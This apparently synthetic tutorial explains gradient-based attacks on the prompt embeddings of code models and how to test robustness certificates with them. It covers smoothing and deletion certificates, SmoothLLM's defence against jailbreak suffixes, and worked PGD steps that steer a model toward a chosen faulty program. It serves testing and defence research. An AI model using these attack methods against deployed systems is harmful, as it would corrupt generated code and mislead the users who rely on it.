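# Gradient-based attacks on the prompt embeddings of code models, and how to test a robustness certificate with them

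## Code models, prompt embeddings and robustness certificates

A code model is a language model that writes, completes or classifies program code. A programmer gives it a prompt, which may be a comment, a half-written function or a few examples, and the model continues from there. *The Security Budget of Code-LLM Prompt Hardening* (Tai, 2026) lists edits to the prompt that look harmless to a human reader but can change the program the model writes, such as replacing an instruction verb with a synonym, renaming a variable or adding a comment.

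Some researchers study this sensitivity by attacking the model, searching for a small change to the input that makes the program wrong or insecure. Others try to prove that no such change exists within a stated limit, and a successful proof is called a robustness certificate. The assumptions or software behind a proof can be wrong, so it makes sense to attack certified systems too. The most direct attacks change the vectors into which a model converts its prompt.

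### From prompt to program

Take a prompt that asks for the body of a short Python function:

```python
def count_even(numbers):
    """Return how many of the numbers are even."""
```

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, the units that the model processes. A token can be a whole word, a fragment of a word, a bracket or a run of spaces. This prompt comes to about twenty tokens, depending on the tokenizer. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, which may have 130,000 entries in a recent model. That number is the index of a row in a table that the model learned in training. The row is the token's embedding, a vector of perhaps 4,096 numbers. The twenty rows, stacked in order, form the prompt embedding, a matrix with 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 entries.

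*A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) notes that a token's input embedding does not depend on the surrounding tokens or on its position, so `numbers` has the same vector in every prompt that contains it. The later layers of the model combine the rows of the matrix and produce a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A decoding rule picks one as the next token, and the process repeats until the function is complete. The tokenizer then converts the token numbers back into text.

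Nguyen, Ton and colleagues (2026) describe the same sequence in *NOIR*, a system for keeping prompts private. They warn that small changes to tokens or embeddings can severely damage the generated code. They were concerned about noise that a client adds on purpose to hide a prompt from a cloud provider, so the problem arises even when nobody is trying to break the program.

A good completion of the example is `return sum(1 for n in numbers if n % 2 == 0)`. Changing the 0 to a 1 makes the function count odd numbers instead, but it still runs and returns a plausible integer. Unit tests can catch this error by calling the function on chosen inputs and comparing each result with the right answer. For example, `count_even([1, 2, 4])` should return 2, but the faulty version returns 1. Both versions return 1 for `count_even([1, 2])`, so a test suite with only that case would pass the faulty program.

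The usual summary of such tests is pass@1, the share of tasks whose first generated program passes all its unit tests. For $N$ tasks,

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{the first program for task } i \text{ passes its tests}],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 function-completion problems, Tai measured 36% for CodeLlama-7B and 84% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, both with weights compressed to four bits. One task is worth about 0.6 of a percentage point, so differences of a point or two between runs mean little. The set-up matters as well: CodeLlama scored 46% in a run at higher precision on 50 of the tasks, a gap that mixes the effect of precision with the choice of tasks.

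Pass@1 is an average over prompts exactly as the benchmark wrote them. A model that solves `count_even` may fail it after a slight change to the prompt, and an 84% score doesn't measure how small that change can be. Finding the smallest change that causes a failure is a worst-case problem and requires a search.

### Why the weights give an attacker gradients

A user of a hosted assistant sends and receives text. Anyone with the model's weights has white-box access, which means they can run each step of the computation, read every intermediate value and, most usefully, take derivatives.

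Write $E$ for the prompt embedding and $y_1, \dots, y_m$ for the tokens of a correct program. A natural loss is the negative log-probability that the model assigns to that program:

$$L(E) = -\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p(y_t \mid E, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Everything between $E$ and $L$ consists of matrix products and other operations that have derivatives, at least almost everywhere. Backpropagation, the algorithm behind the training of neural networks, can therefore compute how $L$ responds to each entry of $E$. Training keeps the data fixed and adjusts the weights. An attacker freezes the weights and adjusts the input. The result is a gradient $G$ with the same shape as $E$, and for a small change $\Delta$

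$$L(E + \Delta) \approx L(E) + \sum_{i,j} G_{ij}\,\Delta_{ij}.$$

One backward pass computes all 81,920 slopes and takes about as much compute as a few forward passes. The attacker can then move $E$ in the direction that makes the correct program less likely or, with a different loss, makes a chosen faulty program more likely. Projected gradient descent repeats such steps and projects $E$ back onto the allowed set after each one.

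The process is not differentiable at either end. At the input, a table lookup converts text to token IDs, and there is no infinitesimal step from `count` to `sum`. At the output, the decoder picks discrete tokens, and a unit test either passes or fails. The loss is therefore only a proxy for the attacker's goal. The generated program may still be correct after a large rise in $L$, perhaps because the model has only become more likely to write a different correct program. To know whether an attack worked, the tester has to generate the code and run the tests.

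In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used gradients of this sort to optimise a single vector placed in front of a prompt, with the model's weights frozen. They targeted reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. On 50 school mathematics problems, the vector made a model called R1-Llama run to the 4,000-token limit every time, compared with 2% of the time without it. The effect disappeared when they replaced the vector with the embedding of the nearest real token.

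It disappeared because the vector they had found was not the embedding of any token, and almost no vectors are token embeddings. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are only finitely many prompts of length $n$, namely $V^n$, and the embedding matrix of each is an isolated point in a continuous space of $n \times 4{,}096$ dimensions. If one entry of that matrix changes by a millionth, the new matrix almost certainly corresponds to no text. The model still computes an output from it, because its arithmetic works on any matrix of the right shape.

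### How far apart the tokens lie

An attack "of size 0.1" means little without a sense of scale. A rough estimate needs only two figures. Zhang and colleagues give about 0.02 as the standard deviation of the entries in R1-Llama's embedding table, and 4,096 is a common vector length in models of seven or eight billion parameters. Assume that the entries are independent and average zero. The typical length of a token vector is then

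$$0.02 \times \sqrt{4096} = 0.02 \times 64 = 1.28.$$

The difference between two unrelated vectors has twice the variance in each entry, so their distance is $\sqrt{2} \times 1.28 \approx 1.81$. The random variation nearly averages out over so many entries, so under these assumptions almost every token's embedding would have a length within about 3% of 1.28.

Real embedding tables are less regular, but the $\sqrt{2}$ is still a good approximation. It requires unrelated tokens to point in nearly perpendicular directions, which Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested in eight models in *LLaCO*. They took 4,096 tokens from each model and computed each one's cosine with every other eligible token (0 means perpendicular, 1 means the same direction). In Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 99.9% of pairs had a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1.

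The independence assumption fails for a token's nearest neighbours, which matter most to an attacker who wants to turn one token into another. If the entries were independent, a token's best match among some 130,000 tokens would have a cosine of only about 0.07. Jia and colleagues found averages of 0.23 for Qwen3-8B, 0.34 for the Llama model and up to 0.49 for other models. Two vectors of length 1.28 with cosine $a$ are $1.28\sqrt{2(1-a)}$ apart, so the typical nearest neighbour is between 1.3 and 1.6 away instead of 1.8. For one Llama token in a hundred, the nearest neighbour has a cosine of 0.68 or more and is therefore at most about 1.0 away.

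The estimate is less reliable for vector lengths than for directions, because *LLaCO* measured only directions. *Traveling Words* (2023) reports a mean vector length of 3.959 in a model with 768 dimensions, or about 0.14 per entry, which is seven times the 0.02 used above. The 0.02 figure may appeal partly because it is a familiar setting. *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (2026) uses it as the learned table's initial scale, which training can change. None of these measurements come from CodeLlama or Qwen2.5-Coder. Anyone testing those models should compute the row lengths and nearest-neighbour distances from the model's own table, which takes a few lines of code.

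The estimate is still good enough to show what a small radius covers. If the nearest other token is 1.5 away, a vector can move up to 0.75 in any direction and remain closest to the token it started from. An attack that can move each row by at most 0.1 therefore stays much closer to the original token than to any other. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives a measured example from BERT-tiny, a very small language model with a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. Its robustness claims cover changes of up to 0.001 or 0.002 in every entry of an embedding, but even the closest pair of tokens differs by 0.030 in at least one entry. Such a claim can be true without implying anything about swapping one word for another.

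How the size of a change is measured also makes a large difference. If each of the 4,096 entries moves by 0.02, the vector moves by a Euclidean distance of 1.28, which equals its own length.

### What certificates and attacks establish

Before anyone can prove or refute robustness, they need a threat model, a statement of what an attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. For `count_even` it might read: the attacker knows all the weights and may shift each of the twenty rows by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.1, but may not add or remove tokens. In symbols, following the form in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), the allowed changes are a set such as

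$$T = \{\Delta : \|\Delta\| \le \varepsilon\},$$

where the double bars stand for the chosen measure of size and $\varepsilon$ is the radius. For images, a small radius has an intuitive meaning, since nobody can see the change. Delattre and Cao (2025), in their tutorial *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, point out that prompts have no clear equivalent. Inserting the word "not" is a tiny edit by character count and reverses the instruction. The choice of threat model is therefore a judgement, and a certificate is only as interesting as the set it covers.

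A robustness certificate is a proved statement that no change in $T$ alters a given property of the output, for example that the program passes its tests. Some certificates hold with certainty and others with a stated confidence. To see how they relate to attacks, let $R$ be the size of the smallest change that really does break the property for one prompt. Nobody knows $R$. A valid certificate with radius $r$ proves that $R$ is at least $r$. A successful attack of size $s$ proves that $R$ is at most $s$, because it exhibits a change that does the damage. Together they give

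$$r \le R \le s.$$

Suppose the certificate guarantees robustness to perturbations up to size 0.05, and the smallest successful attack found so far has size 0.30. The true robustness limit lies somewhere between the two, and a tighter proof or a stronger attack would narrow the gap. If someone then finds a successful attack of size 0.04, it contradicts the certificate. Either the proof or its implementation contains an error, or the attack violated the threat model, or, if the certificate holds only with a stated confidence, this is one of the failures its error rate allows for.

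A failed attack supplies neither number. If a search up to size 0.10 finds nothing, $R$ may still be 0.06 or 3, because the search followed only a few paths through a space of 81,920 dimensions and may have missed the harmful point. How much a failure should count depends entirely on how likely the search was to find a violation if there was one, and that likelihood needs separate evidence.

The same reasoning works for a whole benchmark. Delattre and Cao define certified robust accuracy as the fraction of inputs for which the output is provably correct throughout the allowed set. Suppose a model solves 138 of HumanEval's 164 tasks, a certificate covers 60 of those 138, and an attack within the same radius breaks 50 others. Then between 60 and 88 tasks are robust. The 28 solved tasks that were neither certified nor broken are undecided, so it would be a mistake to report all 88 as robust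 because the attack didn't break them.

The design of an attack matters at least as much as how long its search runs. Delattre and Cao recall that many proposed defences relied on hiding or distorting gradients and failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind. If the certified system rewrites the prompt before passing it to the model, an adaptive attack has to account for the rewriting, because an attack on the bare model tests a different system. The loss also has to match the certified property. If a certificate bounds a numerical quantity computed from the model, a prompt that makes the program fail its tests contradicts the certificate only if it also pushes that quantity past the bound.

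### Who can run the attacks

Developers can run all of this on their own models, whether or not they publish the weights. Anyone else can do the same with an open-weight model, because its weights can be downloaded. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) point out in *Soft Prompt Threats* that an adversary with an open model has complete access to its weights and activations and does not need to work through text. People who can only send text to a hosted model cannot submit perturbed vectors or compute gradients through it, but they can still try edited prompts and look at the programs it returns.

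A university group or an individual can get the necessary hardware. Tai fitted CodeLlama-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and two other code models, one at a time, on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory by storing the weights in four bits. This compression changes the model slightly, so an attack or certificate obtained this way applies to the four-bit version, and testing the full-precision model requires another run.

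## Stating what the certificate claims

Papers tend to report a certificate as a theorem and an average radius. A tester needs a single sentence that an experiment could prove false. For `count_even` it might read:

> If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.02, then with 99.9% confidence, more than half of the system's noisy generations for this prompt will pass the unit tests after any shift of the prompt embedding by a total Euclidean distance below 0.049.

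The sentence specifies six things, and changing any of them changes the claim. It covers one prompt, while another certificate might cover a whole benchmark or a typical prompt from some distribution. The perturbations are shifts of the embedding, with a norm and a radius. The output property is that most noisy generations pass, which is weaker than the program's text never changing. The deployed system is the model together with its noise. The confidence is 99.9%, and the sixth item is the assumption about the noise.

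It helps to write the quantifiers out. Let $A(E)$ mean that the property holds at embedding $E$, and let $T$ be the set of allowed changes. A worst-case certificate has the form

$$\Pr\big[\text{for every } \Delta \in T,\ A(E+\Delta) \text{ holds}\big] \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where the probability covers only the certifier's luck in sampling. An average-case guarantee has the form

$$\Pr_{\Delta}\big[A(E+\Delta) \text{ holds}\big] \ge 1-\varphi,$$

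where $\Delta$ itself is random. One harmful $\Delta$ is evidence against the worst-case statement, and it is compatible with the average-case one. Both kinds appear in the literature under the name "robustness certificate".

A certificate's confidence level usually applies to a single prompt. If a team certifies 138 prompts at $\alpha = 0.001$ each, the chance that at least one certificate is wrong could be as high as 13.8%. A claim about all 138 together needs a smaller $\alpha$ for each.

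### Gaussian noise on the embedding

Randomized smoothing replaces a model's single answer with a vote. The system adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every entry of the prompt embedding, generates a program, runs the tests, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. Let $p$ be the probability that a program generated from a noisy embedding passes the tests. The certificate bounds how far $p$ can fall when an attacker shifts the original embedding by a vector $\Delta$ of length $\delta$.

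The value of $p$ at the original embedding doesn't determine which noisy points pass, so the proof has to cover the least favourable arrangement. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds it with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about hypothesis tests. In the Gaussian case, this arrangement has a flat boundary perpendicular to $\Delta$, with every point on the near side passing and every point beyond it failing. Only the coordinate along $\Delta$ then matters, so the problem becomes one-dimensional.

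For the noise to land on the passing side with probability $p$, the boundary must be at a distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the original embedding, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The attacker's shift moves the centre of the noise towards the boundary by $\delta$. The new probability of passing is therefore at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

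which stays above one half as long as $\delta$ is less than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Nothing in this argument depends on the architecture of the model, so it works for a network of any size.

In practice the certifier has to estimate $p$ from votes. If 1,000 noisy copies of `count_even` all produce passing programs, $p$ could still be below 1. The smallest $p$ for which 1,000 passes in a row have a probability of at least 0.001 satisfies $p^{1000} = 0.001$, which gives $p = 0.9931$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9931)$ is about 2.46, the certified radius is $2.46\sigma$, or 0.049 when $\sigma = 0.02$.

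The certified radius of 0.049 is far too small to cover the swap of one token for another, since a token's nearest neighbour is typically between 1.3 and 1.6 away on the estimate in the previous section. The radius also applies to the whole matrix, so an attacker who moves all twenty rows equally can move each by only $0.049/\sqrt{20} \approx 0.011$ and stay inside it, whereas the threat model in the previous section allowed 0.1 per row.

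Ten thousand unanimous votes give a radius of $3.20\sigma$, which is only 30% more than one thousand give, for ten times the computation. If only 900 of 1,000 votes are passes, the radius falls to about $1.1\sigma$. Adding more noise can also increase the radius, but at $\sigma = 0.02$ the noise added to each row is already as long as the token vector itself. A radius of 1.3 would need $\sigma \approx 0.53$, which would make the noise more than twenty-five times as long as the token vector. Even at $\sigma = 0.02$, the example's assumption of a unanimous vote is optimistic.

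A vote on "passes the tests" produces a verdict rather than the program a programmer wants. If the tests are available when the system runs, it can return any program that passes. Otherwise, the certificate describes how often noisy generation succeeds, and someone still has to decide which program to use.

The threshold of one half is a choice. For a general threshold $\tau$, Delattre and colleagues give

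$$R = \sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(\tau)\big).$$

They certified a safety filter that labels a combination of text and image as "Unsafe", and set $\tau = 4.6 \times 10^{-5}$. With that threshold, the unanimous vote above would give a radius of $6.4\sigma$ instead of $2.46\sigma$, but the certified property would be much weaker because only about one noisy copy in 22,000 has to be labeled "Unsafe". Radii with different thresholds are therefore not comparable.

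To contradict a Gaussian certificate, a tester has to find a shift shorter than $R$ at which the true probability of passing is at or below the threshold. The tester should draw fresh noise around the shifted embedding, count the passes, and show that an upper confidence limit on the probability lies below the threshold. A single wrong program from the bare model at the shifted embedding is not enough, nor is a single failure under noise. When $\tau$ is one half, a few hundred samples are usually enough. With the filter's threshold, even a tester who saw no "Unsafe" votes would need roughly 65,000 samples before a 95% upper limit fell below $\tau$.

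### Deleting or replacing tokens

Gaussian noise can't be added directly to text, so certificates for edited prompts use other kinds of randomness. The simplest to follow is random deletion, where the system removes each token independently with probability $\psi$, classifies what is left, and takes a vote over many such copies.

Suppose an attacker replaces $r$ tokens. With probability $\psi^r$ the deletion removes all the replaced tokens, and the remaining text is then exactly what the original prompt could have produced. In the worst case every other copy votes wrongly. The probability $p'$ of a correct vote on the edited prompt therefore satisfies

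$$p' \ge p - (1 - \psi^r).$$

With $p = 0.9931$, as before, the right-hand side stays above one half only if $\psi^r$ exceeds 0.507. To certify a single substitution, the system has to delete more than half of the prompt. Three substitutions require a deletion rate of about 80%, which would leave four tokens of `count_even`, and that seems too few for any model to write the function. A long news article or an email can lose most of its words and still have an obvious topic, which may explain why the method has done best on document classification.

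*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) makes the deletion rate depend on length. Its main setting keeps about the same number of tokens from every text, except that short inputs have a minimum deletion rate. If it keeps 60 tokens, a text of 120 tokens loses half of them and one of 600 loses 90%. With a vote as strong as the one above, the longer text is certified against six substitutions and the shorter one against none. Inserting or removing a token changes the length and therefore the deletion rate, so *AdaptDel* needs a more complicated bound than the one shown here. The resulting certificate covers edit distance, meaning any combination of up to $r$ insertions, deletions and substitutions.

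They tested the method with RoBERTa, an older type of language model, on spam detection, unreliable news and two sentiment datasets. The mean certified radius was on average more than 50% larger than with earlier methods. They also report that the median number of texts inside the certified region grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. By a rough count, that amounts to only four or five more edits, because in a text of 500 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000, each additional substitution multiplies the number of reachable texts by several million.

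A counterexample here is a text within $r$ edits of the original on which the vote changes. The edits must be counted in tokens. Changing one letter of a variable name can change how the tokenizer splits the name, so that one change may count as several edits.

Other systems replace words instead of deleting them. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, first ask a language model to rank the words of the input by importance and keep only the top ones. They then pick a few words to retain, swap the others for synonyms, discard the copies whose meaning has drifted, and take a vote. If the shortened text has $n$ words, $s$ of them stay fixed in each copy, and the attacker changes $d$ words, then at least one changed word is among the fixed ones with probability

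$$\Delta_d = 1 - \binom{n-d}{s}\Big/\binom{n}{s}.$$

For $n = 20$ and $s = 2$, $\Delta_d$ is 0.10 for one changed word and 0.28 for three. Wang and colleagues bound the change in any class's probability by $\gamma\Delta_d$, where $\gamma$ is the largest chance that the prediction flips when a changed word survives.

They report average radii of 1.58 words on film-review sentiment (SST-2), 3.51 on news topics (AG News) and 1.16 on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), at 95% confidence, using ChatGPT-3.5 and 1,000 altered copies per input. The best competing method reached 1.38, 3.08 and 0.92. The mathematics result is the most relevant to code because a maths problem also has an exact answer, and changing one word can change it.

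A sentence that reports these figures should also state three conditions. The radius counts changes to the shortened text, and an edit to the original might also change which words the ranking model keeps. Wang and colleagues approximate $\gamma$ by the model's probability for the predicted class, so the value is not a proved maximum. The approximation relies on an independence assumption, which they state in an appendix.

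The last condition, required by the proof, is that two copies are identical whenever their retained words agree, whatever the attacker wrote in the other positions. Synonym substitution violates this condition because a synonym depends on the word it replaces. If the attacker changes "thoughtful" to "polite", the system will look for synonyms of "polite", so the attacker's choice still influences the copy. The proof would work if the system blanked the word out and filled the gap without using the original word. Because the system doesn't do this, a tester has good reason to search inside the stated radius.

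### Text edits and embedding shifts together

An attacker might be able to edit some tokens and also shift some vectors. Separate certificates for edits and shifts do not cover this combination. Suppose 90% of noisy copies vote correctly, and a permitted edit and a permitted shift can each lower that share by up to 30 percentage points. Either one alone leaves a majority of at least 60%, but both together could leave only 30%.

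Delattre and colleagues derive a joint certificate for such attacks. They compare how likely each noisy sample is under the attacked input and under the original. If the noise on the text and the noise on the continuous part are independent, the likelihood ratios for the two parts multiply, and the worst case depends on their product. They solve one equation for a cutoff on this product, then take the worst result over all permitted edits. The resulting certificate covers edits to up to $d$ tokens combined with a shift of up to $\varepsilon$ in the continuous part.

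The continuous part of the input to their safety filter was an image. On 100 examples, the joint certificate allowed an average image shift of 3.76 together with one appended token, compared with 3.99 for an image certificate that allowed no change to the text. Changes anywhere in the text were much harder to cover, with an average of 0.33 certified tokens, down from 1.02 for text alone, because one or two words were often enough to make an unsafe prompt safe. There is no reason to expect better results for code prompts.

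They also attacked the certificate by using gradients to raise the smoothed probability of "Safe", the quantity the certificate bounds. Their "Safe" figure reached 74% at the certified budget and 90% with four extra tokens. They count neither as a violation, because with their threshold the probability would have to exceed 99.995%. A reader who assumed a majority vote would count 74% as a violation. However, they also define the figure as the share of trials in which the smoothed probability crossed the threshold. Under that definition, 74% would be the rate of violations, so their conclusion holds only if the figure is a probability.

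### Guarantees that assume something about the attack

All the certificates so far cover every perturbation in a set, but some guarantees cover only attacks that behave in a particular way. The best-known example is SmoothLLM, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) presents as a randomized defence against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce content it should refuse. Many jailbreaks append an optimised suffix to a request. SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and takes a majority vote on whether the attack worked.

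The guarantee rests on an assumption called $k$-instability: the suffix stops working if at least $k$ of its characters change, and keeps working if fewer do. Given that, the rest is counting. Let the prompt have $m$ characters, $s$ of them in the suffix, and let each copy have $M$ random positions changed. The probability that a copy breaks the attack is

$$b = \sum_{i=k}^{\min(M,s)} \binom{s}{i}\binom{m-s}{M-i}\Big/\binom{m}{M},$$

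ignoring the small chance that a random replacement happens to be the same character. With an odd number $N$ of copies, the defence succeeds with probability

$$\sum_{t > N/2}\binom{N}{t}\,b^t(1-b)^{N-t}.$$

Suppose a 120-character prompt has a 40-character suffix, and the defence makes six changes in each of eleven copies. If $k = 2$, then $b$ is 0.65 and the defence succeeds 86% of the time. If $k = 4$, then $b$ drops to 0.09 and the defence succeeds about 0.02% of the time. Adding copies pushes the success rate towards 100% when $k = 2$ and towards zero when $k = 4$. The result depends mostly on $k$, a property of the attacker's suffix that the defender doesn't control.

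The same arithmetic would apply to a suffix that makes a code model write insecure programs. The certificate assumes that changing $k$ characters of the suffix disables it and that changing fewer does not. For every suffix that meets this assumption, it claims that the vote rejects the attack with at least the calculated probability. A suffix that survives $k$ or more changes does not meet the assumption, so it does not contradict the formula, but it does show that the guarantee does not protect the system against that attack. Contradicting the formula would take a suffix that meets the assumption and still beats the vote more often than the calculation allows. A later section takes up the empirical question of whether real suffixes meet the assumption.

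### Guarantees about random changes

Most prompts that differ from a benchmark's wording do so by accident, through typing errors or a different layout. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) certify models against such changes in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*. They give an average-case guarantee that, for a certified example, no more than 10% of random variants of the prompt lead to a wrong answer.

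The method uses the margin, the amount by which the correct answer's score exceeds that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. Random changes to the prompt shift the mean of the margin and spread out its values. By Chebyshev's inequality, a random quantity falls more than $c$ standard deviations from its mean with probability at most $1/c^2$. So if the mean margin under random changes is at least $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ standard deviations above zero, at most 10% of the changed prompts can flip the answer.

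They tested three open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters on classification tasks in which the first generated token is the answer. For format changes, this method certified between 8% and 9% of examples. Subtracting a prediction of the average shift from the scores raised this to 17% for Llama, 36% for Olmo and 56% for Qwen, but usually reduced accuracy somewhat on unaltered prompts. For typing errors and similar changes to the text, it raised Qwen's share from 32% to 64%. Zhou and colleagues describe the guarantees as conservative, and in their check the models answered almost all variants of certified examples correctly.

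A gradient-based attack cannot refute such a guarantee, because even if it finds a harmful typing error every time, each one could be among the permitted 10%. The appropriate test is to draw new variants at random from the same source and count the failures. In 200 draws, about 20 failures would be consistent with the claim and 40 would be strong evidence against it. Variants from a different source, such as errors by people using another keyboard layout, would instead test whether the guarantee transfers.

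### Certificates for code

Two works from 2026 deal with code specifically. Neither provides a numerical worst-case guarantee for programs that an actual model writes.

Han, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models*, certify models that classify code. In one of their examples, CodeBERT correctly reports a defect in a C function. When an attacker renames the parameters `nbits` and `inverse` to `mp3` and `CPUArchState`, the model reports no defect, although the code still does the same thing. Their system, ENBECOME, makes 100 copies of a piece of code and edits the characters of a random 90% of the identifiers in each. Each name changes consistently throughout a copy, so the program still compiles. The system then takes a vote among the model's predictions for the copies.

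The certificate covers the renaming of up to a given number of identifiers, called the radius. The average radius was 1.63 identifiers out of 6.55 for defect detection, and 2.39 out of 8.20 for clone detection, the task of deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing. In separate experiments with three published attacks on CodeBERT, ENBECOME cut the attacks' average success rate on defect detection from 42% to 10%, while accuracy stayed at about 62%. The remaining successes do not contradict the certificate, because an attack may rename more identifiers than the radius covers, and one of the three attacks also changes the structure of the code. Testing the certificate would require measuring the success rate of renamings within the radius.

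The proof uses the same counting argument as CluCERT. If a function has ten identifiers and each copy leaves one of them unchanged, any given renamed identifier appears in a tenth of the copies. If all 100 votes agree, the lower limit on $p$ is 0.933 at $\alpha = 0.001$, and the condition holds for up to four renamed identifiers. There are two problems, however.

The proof assumes that the edited identifiers are masked, so that no trace of the attacker's choice remains. But the system only inserts, replaces or deletes characters, so an edited `CPUArchState` still looks very different from an edited `inverse`. The same gap between the proof and the system arises with synonyms.

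The proof also multiplies the probability of a correct vote by the probability that a renamed identifier survives, which assumes the two are independent. They may not be, for example if the model is right mainly when one informative name is visible. If $p$ is 0.7 and the function has ten identifiers, multiplying gives a radius of two, while a bound that doesn't assume independence gives a radius of one. The two radii are equal when the votes are unanimous.

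Han and colleagues define the radius $r$ so that up to $r$ renamings are safe, but describe their algorithm's output as a guarantee for fewer than $r$. A tester whose attack succeeds with exactly $r$ renamings should settle which reading applies before claiming that the attack violates the guarantee.

*GenOS* (Priami, 2026) covers model-generated programs and the tools that check and repair them. It treats the workflow as a chain of random steps from a prompt to an interpretation of the task, then to a program, and then to a verdict. At each step, the user declares which outcomes count as equivalent. For example, two sorting functions might count as equivalent if they return the same list, or only if they also leave the input unmodified.

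For each step, Priami defines a defect, which is the largest difference that two equivalent inputs can make to the probabilities of the outcomes. He proves that the defects add up. If replacing one prompt by another changes the interpretation by at most $\varepsilon_0$, and the later steps have defects of at most $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_n$, then for any declared event, such as "the program passes",

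$$|\Pr(\text{event}) - \Pr(\text{event after replacement})| \le \varepsilon_0 + \eta_1 + \dots + \eta_n.$$

With $\varepsilon_0 = 0.02$ and defects of 0.03 and 0.01, a prompt that succeeds 84% of the time could succeed between 78% and 90% of the time after rewording. The bound limits how much behaviour changes but does not imply that the behaviour is good, since two prompts that always produce the same bug satisfy it.

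Priami checked the theory on a sorting task with six hand-picked programs, which he ran on all 121 lists of up to four entries from −1, 0 and 1. Three equivalent prompts each led to an accepted program with probability 0.60. A fourth prompt, with a 5% chance of being read as a request to sort in place, changed the probabilities of the verdicts by 0.005, within the predicted limit of 0.05. A further 20,000 trials with random probabilities produced no violations. The exercise used no language model, and Priami says it validates the definitions and the code. It is still unknown whether any real model has small defects.

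Measuring them would take a lot of sampling. By his formula, estimating the difference between one pair of prompts to within 0.05 at 95% confidence requires about 4,100 programs per prompt if the only outcomes are pass and fail, and about 30,000 if there are five classes of behaviour. The defect is also a maximum over all equivalent inputs, while samples cover only the pairs that somebody tried, so without a proof for the rest, the certificate covers only a finite list of rewordings.

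A counterexample is a pair of prompts that satisfy the certificate's conditions but whose rates for a declared event differ by more than the bound, after allowing for sampling error. Differences in behaviour that the user chose to ignore do not count. For example, if the declared equivalence compares only return values, rewording the prompt so that the generated function overwrites its input does not refute the certificate, even though the change could break a program that calls the function.

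## Running projected gradient descent on prompt embeddings

When the tester has the model's weights, projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual way to look for a shift that contradicts a worst-case certificate. The whole method fits in a few lines:

```
for each restart:
    delta = a starting point inside the allowed set
    repeat N times:
        J     = attack_loss(E + delta)
        g     = gradient of J with respect to delta
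        delta = delta - eta * direction(g)
        delta = project(delta)
        every few steps: generate from E + delta, run the tests
```

The prompt embedding `E` and the model's weights never change. The matrix `delta` has the same shape as `E` and holds the shift. The attacker tries to minimize the attack loss `J`, for example the negative log-probability of a chosen faulty program. `direction` turns the gradient into a step of controlled size, and `project` returns `delta` to the nearest allowed point if the step has left the allowed set. The last line is needed because `J` is only a proxy for the attacker's goal.

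Miljković, Gnjatović and colleagues (2026), in *An Embedding-Space Adversarial Attack against the Qwen Large Language Model*, ran the plainest version of this method on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose chat model. They started with a shift of zero, used only the sign of each gradient entry, and clipped every entry of the shift to between −ε and ε. Their prompt listed three students' maths scores (91, 88 and 62) and asked who had the best result. The model named the student with 91 before the attack and the student with 88 after it, in the exact sentence they had targeted, although the prompt's text hadn't changed. This is one selected example, and they don't report ε, the step size or the number of steps, so we can't tell whether the shift was small compared with the distance between token embeddings.

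### One step in numbers

Take an embedding with only three entries, a limit of ε = 0.010 on each entry, and a step size of η = 0.003. After some earlier steps the shift is

$$\delta = (-0.008,\ 0.003,\ 0.000),$$

and backpropagation returns the gradient $g = (2, -2, 1)$. The attacker should lower the first and third entries and raise the second. A signed step ignores how steep each slope is and moves every entry by exactly 0.003, which gives $(-0.011,\ 0.006,\ -0.003)$. The first entry is now outside its range, so the projection clips it:

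$$\delta = (-0.010,\ 0.006,\ -0.003).$$

Multiplying the actual move by the gradient predicts that the loss will fall by 0.013.

Suppose instead that the limit of 0.010 applies to the Euclidean length of the whole shift. The attacker then divides the gradient by its length, which is 3, and the same step size gives a move of $(-0.002,\ 0.002,\ -0.001)$. The new shift is $(-0.010,\ 0.005,\ -0.001)$, with a length of 0.0112. The projection multiplies this shift by 0.010/0.0112, which gives $(-0.0089,\ 0.0045,\ -0.0009)$.

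Both versions discard the overall size of the gradient, which can vary enormously between prompts and is close to zero when the model gives one next token a probability near 1. A step proportional to the raw gradient might then barely change the embeddings.

### Which rows may move

If a certificate covers the whole prompt embedding, the attacker should be able to change every row when testing it. If the system wraps the user's text in fixed instructions, the tester has to check whether the certificate also covers the rows that encode those instructions. The tester can freeze a row by setting its gradient to zero.

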